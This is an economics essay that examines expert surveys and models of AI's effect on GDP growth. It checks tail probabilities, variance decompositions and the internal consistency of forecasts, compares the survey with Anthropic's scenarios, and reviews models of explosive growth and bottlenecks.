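Beyond the 90th percentile, the estimated chance of extreme growth depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The economists' median 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth under rapid progress are 1.2, 3.3 and 5.5 percent. A bell curve fitted to these numbers gives growth above 10 percent a chance of about 1 in 28,000. A curve with fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) and the same 10th and 90th percentiles gives about 1 in 140. Both curves are equally compatible with the economists' answers, but the second makes growth above 10 percent about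 200 times as likely.

The pooled chance of 1.5 percent is far above 1 in 28,000 because a few economists gave much higher forecasts than the median. But each of their curves has the same weakness.

Karger and colleagues also cap growth at 10 percent in the pooled distribution, to keep a few very high forecasts from swamping the rest. Forecasts of 11 percent and 30 percent then count the same, so the results can show the probability of growth above 10 percent but not the probability of growth above 15 or 30 percent.

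The raw percentiles also give a lower bound on the chance of extreme growth, without a fitted curve. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts put their 90th percentile at 15.9 percent or higher, so each of them sees at least a 10 percent chance of growth above that rate. Averaged equally across all the AI experts, the chance is at least 2.5 percent.

The same method suggests that the charted 10.4 percent is somewhat low. A quarter of the AI experts put their 50th percentile for growth at 10 percent or more. Each of them therefore sees at least a 50 percent chance of such growth, which implies a group chance of at least 12.5 percent. The chart's weights may explain the difference if the people who expect the fastest growth consider rapid progress less likely than their colleagues do.

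A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking directly for the probability that growth will exceed 10, 15 and 30 percent. People find small probabilities hard to judge, but their answers wouldn't depend on a statistician's choice of curve.

### What the economists disagree about

A pooled distribution can be wide because economists disagree about how fast AI will progress or how it will affect growth, or because each of them is unsure. Karger and colleagues separate these sources by splitting the variance, which is the average squared distance of outcomes from their mean.

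They start with each economist's unconditional growth distribution, growth distribution under rapid progress, and probability of rapid progress. From these they calculate the economist's implied growth distribution under slow or moderate progress, which they treat as one scenario. They then imagine drawing a scenario, an economist, and finally a growth rate from that economist's distribution for that scenario.

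The total variance is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' mean growth rates. Within a scenario, growth rates vary because each economist is unsure of the rate and because the economists' expected rates differ. The variance between scenarios comes partly from each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen and partly from differences in the probabilities they give to rapid progress.

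| Source of variance in growth, 2025–2029 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% |

The two within-scenario parts add up to 94.9 percent of the variance (before rounding). Knowing how fast AI progresses would therefore remove little of the uncertainty about growth. The standard deviation of growth (the square root of the variance) is 1.49 percentage points overall, 1.36 points if progress is slow or moderate, and 1.98 points if progress is rapid.

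Disagreement about AI's effects is roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress, with shares of 19.4 and 0.3 percent for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham, who concluded from published estimates that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

### Whether Cunningham is wrong

Cunningham compared 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest is Acemoglu's, in which AI affects only a small share of tasks. The two highest, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI automates most or all work within about two decades. The estimates are plainly for different kinds of AI. The economists in the survey all read the same three scenario descriptions, and few expect growth anywhere near 18 percent in any of them.

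The arithmetic of the decomposition also matters. Disagreement about AI progress contributes:

variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress × (growth gap between the scenarios)²

If economists think rapid progress adds little to growth, this product is small even when they disagree widely about AI progress. The published shares imply a gap of only about 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of about 8 points in the probabilities. If the gap were roughly 7 points and the probabilities were the same, disagreement about AI progress would matter as much as disagreement about its effects. With a larger gap, it would matter more.

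The opposite is true in Karger and colleagues' example of two hypothetical forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 40 percent chance and expects it to add 6 percentage points to growth, while the other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects it to add 3.6 points. If both are fairly sure of their growth rates within each scenario, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about its effects for only 3 percent.

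So Cunningham can be right about modelers while Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed. These economists mostly agree that even rapid AI progress would have only a mild effect on growth, so their disagreement about how likely it is makes little difference to their growth forecasts.

The exact shares may also be wrong, because "rapid progress" has no upper limit. One economist may picture AI that barely meets the definition, while another pictures far more capable systems. If their growth forecasts differ for this reason, the method counts the difference as disagreement about economics, although it is really about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is minor, because respondents' written explanations mostly describe similar departures from the scenarios. For the ranking to reverse, about half of the 16.1 percent would have to be disagreement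 about AI.

Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario hides more of the disagreement about AI. The economists differ most over the probability of slow progress, with the middle half of their estimates running from 17 to 60 percent, and the decomposition doesn't include this spread in disagreement about AI. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, and a rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would shift only about 1 percent of the variance.

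A third problem is that some people give inconsistent answers. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 50 percent chance, and the standard deviation of their growth forecast is 2 points under rapid progress but only 1 point overall. Rapid progress alone would contribute 0.5 × 2², or 2, to a total variance of 1, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues discarded such cases, which made up 11 to 21 percent of the economists' distributions, depending on the question and date.

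The discarded economists are unlikely to be a random selection, because answers fail this test when someone considers rapid progress likely and thinks it could bring very high or very uncertain growth, but gives a narrow range for growth overall. Removing them probably leads to an underestimate of how much the pace of AI matters. Their answers may also be sensible and only look inconsistent because a bell curve fits them badly.

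The ranking of the two kinds of disagreement probably survives these objections, but the ratio of 50 to 1 shouldn't be taken literally.

### How small chances affect average GDP

Growth compounds, so a small chance of very fast growth can greatly raise average future GDP. Suppose an economy has an even chance of growing by 2 percent or 10 percent a year for 25 years. It ends up either 1.6 or 10.8 times as large as it started. The average is 6.2 times, which corresponds to steady growth of about 7.6 percent a year. Steady growth at 6 percent, the average of the two rates, would make the economy only 4.3 times as large.

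When uncertainty about the growth rate roughly follows a bell curve and the rate stays the same throughout, a simple approximation applies:

extra growth ≈ (standard deviation of the growth rate)² × years / 2

The standard deviation of the economists' pooled growth forecast for the late 2040s is 2.17 percentage points. If average growth over a full 25 years were this uncertain, average GDP at the end would match steady growth at about 0.6 percentage points above the average rate (0.0217² × 25 / 2 ≈ 0.006). The effect would be smaller if fast and slow years partly cancelled each other out.

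This makes the 10 percent cap more important than it looks. The table assumes a 99 percent chance that growth is 2.5 percent for 25 years and a 1 percent chance that it is much faster.

| Growth in the 1 percent case | Average GDP after 25 years (start = 1) | Equivalent steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.85 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 1.94 | 2.7% |
| 30% | 8.9 | 9.1% |

A 1 percent chance of 30 percent growth accounts for almost four fifths of average GDP. The last two rows look the same in the survey's pooled distribution, because it treats all growth above 10 percent as 10 percent. Estimating average GDP in 2050 from these data therefore requires an assumption about the most extreme forecasts.

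An average of 8.9 would also be a poor prediction, because there is a 99 percent chance that GDP will be only 1.85 times its starting level. A government planning its pension system would want to know the likely outcome and its range. The average matters more to an investor who owns a share of the whole economy and would earn enormous returns in the unlikely case.

### A precedent from climate economics

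Climate economists faced the same problem earlier because emissions and the damage from warming depend on how rich the world becomes. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) surveyed experts on growth in income per person up to 2100 and compared the answers with a statistical analysis of past growth. With both methods, it found much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed. The median growth rate was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

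Each growth rate in such a distribution corresponds to a path for income. At the 10th percentile, growth is about 0.7 percent a year, and income per person in 2100 is 1.9 times its 2010 level. At the median, income is 6.5 times its 2010 level, and at the 90th percentile, where growth is about 3.5 percent a year, it is 22 times. The average across all paths is around 10 times the 2010 level, well above the median.

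The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), an early presentation of the survey, combines the answers of the first 11 experts. Each expert gave five percentiles, compared with three in the AI survey. The researchers averaged each percentile across the experts and fitted a bell curve to the averages. The curve had a mean of 2.29 percent and a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points.

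The presentation also lists a bell curve for each expert, so the result of pooling them can be calculated. The experts' means range from 0.6 to 4.3 percent, and averaging the percentiles removes most of that disagreement. Pooling the same 11 curves instead raises the standard deviation to about 1.6 points and the chance of growth above 5 percent a year from about 0.9 to 4.7 percent.

Over longer periods, extreme growth rates imply absurd incomes. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert et al., 2021) gives probabilistic projections of population, GDP and emissions to 2300. Growth of 5 percent a year for 279 years would multiply income per person more than 800,000 times, to over $10 billion. No country has grown that fast for nearly that long. An expert survey put the 99th percentile of long-run growth at 4.4 percent, which suggests a limit, but even a small change in the limit has an enormous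 effect over three centuries.

Limits on AI growth forecasts are harder to justify from history, because people who expect explosive growth argue that AI would break from past growth patterns. Karger and colleagues could show how much their result depends on the 10 percent cap by repeating the calculation with caps of 20 and 40 percent.

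## Checking whether a survey and a model describe the same economy

If AI progress is rapid, the median economist in the Chicago Fed survey expects GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent. Much of the gap comes from how the two scenarios are defined, since they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about what AI can do and who stays in the labor force.

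### What "rapid" and "extreme" mean

| | Survey: rapid progress | Model: extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks | Can affect half of all work, or 80% of knowledge work |
| How much people use it | Each respondent decides | For 60% of the work it can affect |
| Robots | Can work in any home or factory | None |
| Date of the AI described | End of 2030 | Start of 2030 |
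| Growth figure | Average annual rate for 2025–2029 (3.3%) and 2045–2049 (3.5%) | Rate for the twelve months to January 2030 (15.4%) |
| Level of GDP | No question | 32.4% above the no-AI path |
| Growth without AI | Not specified | 2% a year |
| Labor force participation | Falls to 59.3% by 2030 | Same as without AI |
| Unemployment, start of 2030 | 6.0% | 11.9% |

The survey's 3.3 percent and the model's 15 percent cannot be compared directly, if only because they cover different periods. The model's figure is for the last and fastest year of the scenario, while the survey's is an average that includes 2025, when AI had barely affected GDP. Korinek and colleagues publish a GDP index for each scenario, which makes it possible to calculate approximate five-year averages.

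| | Growth in the year to January 2030 | Average growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 2.4% | about 2.3% |
| Substantial scenario | 5.4% | about 3.6% |
| Extreme scenario | 15.4% | about 7.9% |
| Economists, slow progress | No question | 2.0% |
| Economists, rapid progress | No question | 3.3% |

On this basis, the economists' forecast for rapid progress is just below the substantial scenario, and its distance from the extreme scenario shrinks from 12 percentage points to less than 5.

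The survey's AI also arrives almost a year later than the model's, which accounts for more of the difference. Delaying the extreme scenario by a year would put GDP at the start of 2030 about 16 percent above the no-AI path, and growth over the five years would average about 5 percent.

Such arithmetic can't correct for the difference between what AI can do and how much it is used. AI in the survey's rapid description is more capable than AI in the extreme scenario, and it comes with capable robots, so the economists would forecast higher growth than the scenario if they considered capability alone. Their lower figure must come from their beliefs about adoption, time savings, investment and employment, but we can't tell from the growth forecast which of these beliefs are responsible.

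Comparing unemployment rates is also misleading, because people who lose their jobs in the model keep looking for work, while the economists expect many of them to leave the labor force. The share of adults who have a job is a fairer comparison. The economists' medians for rapid progress imply a share of about 56 percent in 2030, with 59.3 percent of adults in the labor force and 6 percent of those unemployed. CBO's *Economic Outlook Slides* (2026) projects that participation will fall only from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036. With participation near 62 percent, the extreme scenario's unemployment rate leaves about 55 percent of adults in work. Under rapid progress, then, the economists expect employment almost as low as in the extreme scenario, but less than half its average growth.

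The assumed rate of growth without AI matters little for 2030, since the model's 2 percent matches the economists' median under slow progress, but it matters more for the late 2040s. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) projects average growth of 1.3 percent in the last of its three decades. The economists' 3.5 percent is 2.2 points above that rate and 1.5 points above their own forecast for slow progress.

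### Do the forecasts for output and workers agree?

GDP growth roughly equals growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked, so we can check the economists' answers to separate questions against one another. The checks here and below are calculations from published medians, which come from different people, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any one economist made a mistake.

For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the medians are 4.0 percent for labor productivity growth and 3.5 percent for GDP growth. For both to hold, hours worked would have to shrink by about 0.5 percent a year.

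The participation forecasts support the same conclusion. They fall from 59.3 percent in 2030 to 55.0 percent in 2050, which would by itself shrink the labor force by about 0.4 percent a year. Population growth offsets some of this. CBO's *Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the civilian population aged 16 and over will grow from about 270 million today to 301 million in 2056, or nearly 0.4 percent a year. But CBO expects total population growth to slow to 0.1 percent a year after the next decade. The labor force in the late 2040s would then be somewhere between stable and shrinking by 0.3 percent a year. The unemployment forecast is 6 percent at both dates, so it doesn't change this estimate.

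That leaves 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year unexplained, which shorter working weeks could account for. The gap is too small to support much of a conclusion, because Karger and colleagues lowered this GDP forecast from 4.0 to 3.5 percent just by weighting the economists' answers.

The productivity question also covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. If productivity in the rest of the economy, mostly government and nonprofits, grew by 1 percent a year, productivity growth across the whole economy would be about 3.25 percent. Hours would then have to grow by about 0.25 percent a year for GDP to grow by 3.5 percent, but the forecast decline in participation would tend to reduce hours.

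The forecasts for 2030 fit together less well. Under rapid progress, productivity growth of 3.2 percent and GDP growth of 3.3 percent imply that total hours worked rise by about 0.1 percent a year. But participation falls from 62.6 to 59.3 percent in five years, and unemployment rises from about 4 to 6 percent. Together these cut the share of adults in work by about 1.5 percent a year, so the adult population would have to grow by about 1.6 percent a year for hours to rise that much. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), it grew by 1.25 percent in 2023, 0.85 percent in 2025 and only 0.15 percent in 2026.

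The next table assumes that the adult population grows by 0.4 percent a year on average over the five years.

| Economists' medians, 2025–2029 | Growth in hours that GDP and productivity imply | Growth in employment that participation and unemployment imply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.0% | −0.2% | 0.2 points |
| Moderate progress | +0.1% | −0.4% | 0.5 points |
| Rapid progress | +0.1% | −1.1% | 1.2 points |

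The answers fit together less well when AI progresses faster. If employment fell by 1.1 percent a year, productivity growth of 3.2 percent would produce GDP growth of only about 2.1 percent. For GDP to grow by 3.3 percent, productivity would have to grow by about 4.4 percent, or the remaining workers would have to work much longer hours. Many economists probably adjusted each answer for rapid AI progress separately, without accounting for the effect of lower employment on GDP.

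### Do the forecasts leave room for investment?

The economists' forecasts for labor productivity, total factor productivity (TFP) and the labor share together imply how fast capital grows:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + (1 − labor share) × growth in capital per hour

If capital grows as fast as output, as it roughly does over long periods, this simplifies to TFP growth divided by the labor share. The table applies that rule to the economists' medians.

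| | TFP growth | Labor share | Productivity growth if capital keeps pace | Productivity forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent values | 0.97% | 55.5% | 1.7% | 1.94% (actual) |
| 2030, slow | 1.0% | 55.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2030, moderate | 1.5% | 54.0% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 2030, rapid | 2.0% | 52.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 2050, unconditional | 1.5% | 50.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2050, rapid | 2.5% | 45.0% | 5.6% | 4.0% |

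The forecast is close to the rule under slow progress but 1.6 percentage points below it under rapid progress in the late 2040s. For productivity to grow by only 4.0 percent when TFP grows by 2.5 percent, capital per hour has to grow by about 2.7 percent, more slowly than output. Capital per dollar of output would then fall by about 1.3 percent a year, or by more than a fifth if that continued for twenty years. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, this ratio rises instead, because capital takes over work from people.

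A falling ratio of capital to output can make sense. If a country saves a fixed share of its income, faster growth eventually lowers the ratio, because the same share has to provide capital for an economy that expands more each year. With depreciation of 5 percent a year, moving from 2.0 to 3.5 percent growth eventually lowers the ratio by about 18 percent. But in this forecast, 55 percent of income goes to the owners of capital, who tend to save a larger share of their income than workers do, and AI gives them a new reason to invest.

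The growth figure therefore depends heavily on which survey question an analyst uses. The economists' answer about GDP gives growth of 3.5 percent, while their answers about TFP, the labor share and participation imply more than 5 percent if capital keeps pace with output.

### What the income forecast says about inequality

Under rapid progress, the economists expect median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, or 0.8 percent a year. In the same scenario, they forecast that GDP will be 2.3 times as large in 2050 as in 2025. With about 4 percent more people, GDP per person would be about 2.2 times as high, or growth of a little over 3 percent a year.

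If the median household's income kept up with GDP per person, it would reach about $179,000. A median income of $100,000 would be 44 percent below that.

A shift of income from workers to owners of capital explains less than half of this. If the labor share fell from 55.5 to 45 percent, labor income per person would still be about 1.8 times as high in 2050. A household that lived entirely on wages and kept the same share of total wages would earn about $145,000. That figure would be as low as $100,000 only if pay also became far more unequal or many middle-income households lost an earner.

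The economists' wealth forecast suggests a smaller change. They expect the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of wealth in 2050, up from 71.2 percent in 2023. The other nine tenths' share would fall from about 29 to 20 percent, a drop of roughly 30 percent. Wealth and income differ, but a forecaster who expected middle incomes to fall 44 percent behind would probably expect a larger shift in wealth too.

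AI is not the main reason for the mismatch. Even under slow progress, the median income forecast of $91,864 is about 28 percent below what it would be if median income kept pace with the GDP forecast. Median income has lagged GDP in the past, and the economists may have extended that trend. The income measure also leaves out tax credits and noncash benefits such as food stamps, so a government could share the gains from AI through these without raising measured median income.

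### Putting the economists' adoption forecast into the model

The economists' median forecast for rapid progress is that people will use generative AI in 24.2 percent of work hours at the start of 2030. If an assisted hour counts as AI-assisted work in Anthropic's model, this figure can stand in for the product of the affected share and the diffusion share (m × d). With the substantial scenario's gain per use of 0.45 and a labor share of 0.6:

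0.6 × 0.242 × 0.45 ≈ 0.065

TFP would be about 6.5 percent higher. The economists forecast TFP growth of 2.0 percent a year under rapid progress and 1.0 percent under slow progress, a difference of about 5 percent over five years. The two figures are close enough that reasonable changes to the calculation put its result above or below 5 percent.

| Calculation | TFP gain by 2030 |
|---|---|
| All 24.2% of hours | 6.5% |
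| Without the 3.35% of hours that AI already assisted in late 2024 | 5.6% |
| Only the hours beyond the 8.0% forecast for slow progress | 4.4% |
| All 24.2% of hours, with the 33% gain per hour estimated from the 2024 worker survey | 4.1% |
| Economists' TFP forecasts, rapid compared with slow | 5.0% |

The economists expect so little from such capable AI in large part because they assume limited adoption. Software that matches the rapid description could do practically all knowledge work, which is 62 percent of all work in the model. If people used it for all knowledge work, the same formula would give a TFP gain of about 17 percent. The economists' adoption forecast corresponds to using it for less than two fifths of that work. At that level of use, a standard economic model would produce a productivity forecast close to theirs.

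Adoption explains less of the gap between the economists and the extreme scenario. AI does 30 percent of all work in that scenario, only about a quarter more than the 24.2 percent the economists expect. The short formula gives that scenario a TFP gain of 14.4 percent. Lowering AI use alone to 24.2 percent reduces the TFP gain to 11.6 percent, while lowering the gain per use alone from 0.80 to 0.45 reduces it to 8.1 percent. The survey had no question about time saved per task, so nobody knows whether the economists would accept 0.45, 0.80 or another value.

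The model and the economists are further apart on GDP. With full employment and the substantial scenario's other inputs, raising AI's share of work from 8.0 to 24.2 percent raises GDP by about 13 percent in the model. The economists' forecast for GDP is only 6.5 percent higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Lower employment explains at least half of the gap between the model and the forecasts, because the economists expect about 4.6 percent fewer people in work under rapid progress than under slow progress. Removing those workers from the model would reduce its GDP gain to between 8 and 10 percent. Most of the remaining gap is probably due to additional capital, which the model includes and the economists' productivity forecasts leave out.

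Converting assisted hours into tasks is the weak point here. When AI does a task by itself, no person spends time on it, so the task isn't counted in assisted hours. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of all work and assists a person in a quarter of those cases. In the extreme scenario, it does 30 percent and assists a person in a tenth of them. Assisted work is 3 percent of all work in both scenarios, so on a strict reading, a survey of work hours would find people using AI about 3 percent of the time in either one, even though the GDP gain is almost four times as large in the extreme scenario.

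The error can also go the other way, since using a chatbot for an hour doesn't always save time. Americans already report using generative AI in more than 6 percent of their work hours, which is more than any of the three scenarios, read strictly, implies for 2030. The agreement on TFP shows that the economists' answers are compatible with the model, but that agreement could disappear under a different measure of AI use.

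### Questions that would make the tests decisive

Karger and colleagues mostly checked the consistency of one outcome at a time. Their only check across different outcomes was whether unemployment and the shares of three job categories added up to more than 100 percent. They did not check GDP against productivity and employment.

The existing survey answers could be used to run this check for each economist. Anyone who forecast GDP, productivity, participation and unemployment also implicitly forecast hours worked, apart from changes in the length of the working week. The individual results would show whether the 1.2-point gap in 2030 is present in individual economists' forecasts or appears only when medians from different people are combined. The same check is possible for capital, because anyone who forecast productivity, TFP and the labor share also implicitly forecast capital per hour.

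A new survey could settle more questions, but it would have to define GDP, productivity and the labor share for the same part of the economy and give all respondents the same population projection. Respondents would forecast total hours worked and investment directly, and would forecast growth for the final year as well as the five-year average. The survey would also need to ask separately what share of today's work AI will do alone, what share it will help a person do, and how much time it will save in each case. Researchers could then enter each respondent's answers to these last questions directly into a model such as Anthropic's.

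The survey software could do the accounting while people answer. A forecaster who entered the economists' median answers for 2030 would see that those answers imply employment falling by about 5 percent while hours worked stay roughly the same, and could decide which forecast to change. That choice would be informative, because a forecaster who raised productivity growth to 4.4 percent would be expecting much more from AI than one who cut GDP growth to 2.1 percent.

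## Why forecasts stay mild when some models give explosive growth

The forecasters in the Chicago Fed survey had to imagine that by the end of 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecasts for US growth in the late 2040s were only 3.5 to 5.3 percent a year, depending on the group. Some economic models in which AI can replace human workers produce growth of 12 percent a year, and some produce 30 percent or more.

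*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews three arguments for the high figures, all of which start from AI that can do a worker's job. It defines growth as explosive when world output rises in one year to more than 30 percent above its previous peak, which excludes growth that is only recovery from a disaster.

### Labor that can be multiplied

A country can use its savings to build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. AI that does a worker's job removes this limit, because the country can spend part of its income on both AI workers and machines, and the extra output pays for more of each.

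Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model that has no technological progress:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of human and AI workers, K is capital, and A is the level of technology, which stays fixed. If L and K both double, output doubles too, so growth can continue for as long as people keep saving. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the fraction of income that the country saves. By one estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. When Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

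The result is sensitive to the price of an AI worker. At $50,000, the country would have to save 46 percent of its income, and at $150,000, all of it. The $15,000 price covers computing and electricity but no robot body, and is based on software as efficient as the brain. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that computer hardware never gets cheaper.

Another of the three arguments requires only that automation happen quickly, because a one-time rise in the level of output can look like explosive growth while it lasts. Suppose automation eventually makes output ten times as high and then stops adding to growth. The change adds about 4.7 percent a year to output if it takes fifty years, and 26 percent a year if it takes ten.

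### When growth keeps accelerating

The remaining argument is about research. Once somebody has had an idea, everyone can use it, so an economy with twice as many workers and machines produces twice as much from its existing ideas and also finds new ones. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for growth that keeps getting faster:

λ/φ + β > 1

β is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that people can buy more of rise by 1 percent. The ratio λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent and stays there. A study of the US economy puts this ratio at about 0.32, well below 1 because new ideas get harder to find.

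If investment can multiply only machines, β is roughly capital's share of income, or 0.4. The sum is then 0.72, and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI can do all human work, β is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.32. The sum exceeds 1 for any β above 0.68, so growth can accelerate without perfect substitutes for every input.

Growth can accelerate slowly even when the condition is met. With a sum of 1.32, the growth rate rises by about a quarter each time output doubles. An economy that started at 3 percent a year would reach only about 4 percent after 25 years and would need 94 years to reach 30 percent. In most models, cheap AI workers and quick automation make growth fast, and the research effect then keeps it rising. A forecaster could therefore accept the theory of accelerating growth and still forecast 4 percent growth for the late 2040s.

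Dates matter for the same reason. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even, so someone who agrees with them may still think it unlikely by 2050.

The feedback could be much quicker within AI research, because a company can install a software improvement on all its computers at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out when progress in AI would speed itself up without more computers or human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of computing power both have to grow fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If it only becomes able to do more tasks, companies have to spread the same computing power over more of them.

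Tadepalli measures both the share of tasks and efficiency by a rate of return, which has to be above 1. The estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45, partly because the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns are above 1 in 49 percent of simulations, so the data so far don't settle whether the condition is met. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new systems. A shortage of it could stop the process even if both returns were high.

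Self-accelerating AI research also need not produce explosive GDP growth, because better software still has to reach farms, hospitals and building sites. Tadepalli mentions a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues that treats AI as one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop, which is closer to what a GDP forecaster needs.

### Twelve percent growth with 40 percent of tasks automated

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model built by the research group Epoch AI, combines AI development with the rest of the world economy. In GATE, investors pay for chips and AI research, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. For growth above 30 percent, AI must be able to do between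 50 and 70 percent of these tasks.

By default, Potlogea and Ho's model gives world growth of 23 percent for 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. They therefore added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less; investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do; and people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

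Some East Asian economies grew by about 12 percent in their best years while adopting technology that richer countries already had. The world as a whole can't catch up in this way, because there is no richer economy to adopt technology from.

The weakest part of GATE is investment. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about a quarter of its output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was $500 billion. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and for value that developers can't capture lowers the model's figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap, and they suspect the world invests too little. An economy that spends far less on AI than the model assumes will also grow more slowly than the model predicts.

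GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the difficulty of building robots, which makes its growth too fast. It also leaves out growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which makes it too slow. GATE is stronger evidence that very fast growth is possible than it is for any particular date or rate.

### Tasks that stay slow

The main economic argument for mild growth is that the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete.

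A small example shows how strong this effect is. Tadepalli's formula for research output works almost exactly like the growth models of Aghion and his co-authors and of Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), so it can also stand for an economy whose only inputs are human and AI labor. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the value in Anthropic's model, it becomes:

output = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²)

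α is the share of tasks that AI can do and X is the number of AI workers per human worker. Output without AI is 1. When there are too few AI workers to cover all the tasks they could do, people fill in and output is simply 1 + X.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 1 AI worker per person | With 10 | With 100 | With an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 100 |
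| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 10,000 |

If AI can do half of all tasks, output cannot rise above four times its starting level, however many AI workers there are. People all move to the other half, which doubles what they produce there. Output can double again because the economy can partly replace scarce human work with abundant AI work. Going from 10 to 100 AI workers per person raises output by less than a tenth.

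This limit applies to the level of output, but an economy can grow very fast before reaching it. Reaching four times the starting level takes growth of 5.7 percent a year over 25 years, or 15 percent a year over ten. GATE includes the same kind of bottleneck, with an elasticity of about 0.6. With that elasticity, automating 40 percent of tasks raises the limit to about 3.7 times the starting level, enough for more than a decade of 12 percent growth.

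In the same example, AI would have to take over only a small share of work to produce the economists' forecast. Their growth rates imply that GDP in 2050 would be 41 percent higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. In the formula, AI that costs nothing produces that gain by doing 16 percent of all tasks. With only one AI worker per person, the share is 18 percent. The AI experts' forecasts imply about 22 percent with free AI. These figures are rough because the formula ignores capital, but they are very low for AI that surpasses people at most tasks. If bottlenecks alone were to explain the forecasts, something would have to keep AI out of four fifths of all work in 2050.

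### The forecasters' own reasons

According to Karger and colleagues, economists most often attributed their mild forecasts to the slow and uneven spread of new technology. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers, an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Some of these reasons fit the rapid scenario much better than others.

Slow adoption is a good explanation for the mild forecasts up to 2030, because the scenario describes only what AI can do. One economist pointed out that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected AI to take less time but still more than five years. But by the late 2040s, firms in the scenario will have had this AI for at least 14 years. The economists expect people to use generative AI in 62 percent of work hours by 2050 if progress is rapid, which implies that most of the adoption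 will have happened by then.

Some forecasters expect slow growth in the late 2040s because they think the AI boom will be over by then. One economist wrote that if firms adopt AI mostly between 2040 and 2045, growth in the next five years could be much lower than during the boom. This view is consistent, and it makes 3.5 percent growth in the late 2040s compatible with very fast growth in the 2030s. But the survey had no question about growth between 2030 and 2044. The GDP figures for 2050 assume a steady change over those years, so they would be far too low for anyone who expects an early boom.

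Energy and chips also matter more in the short run. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote about 2030. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects AI to use 7.4 percent of US electricity in 2030 and 15 percent in 2050, up from about 1 percent in 2024, which suggests that economists expect the power plants to be built. The robots in this scenario can do the full range of factory work and would help build the plants, but robots can't create land or issue permits. Erdil and Besiroglu name land and energy among the inputs that could keep growth below explosive rates.

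Of the reasons for mild forecasts, aging fits the scenario worst, because having fewer workers should matter less if AI can do most of their work. The effect is also too small to explain the gap between the forecasts and the models, which is at least 7 percentage points. A labor force shrinking by 0.4 percent a year would lower growth by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

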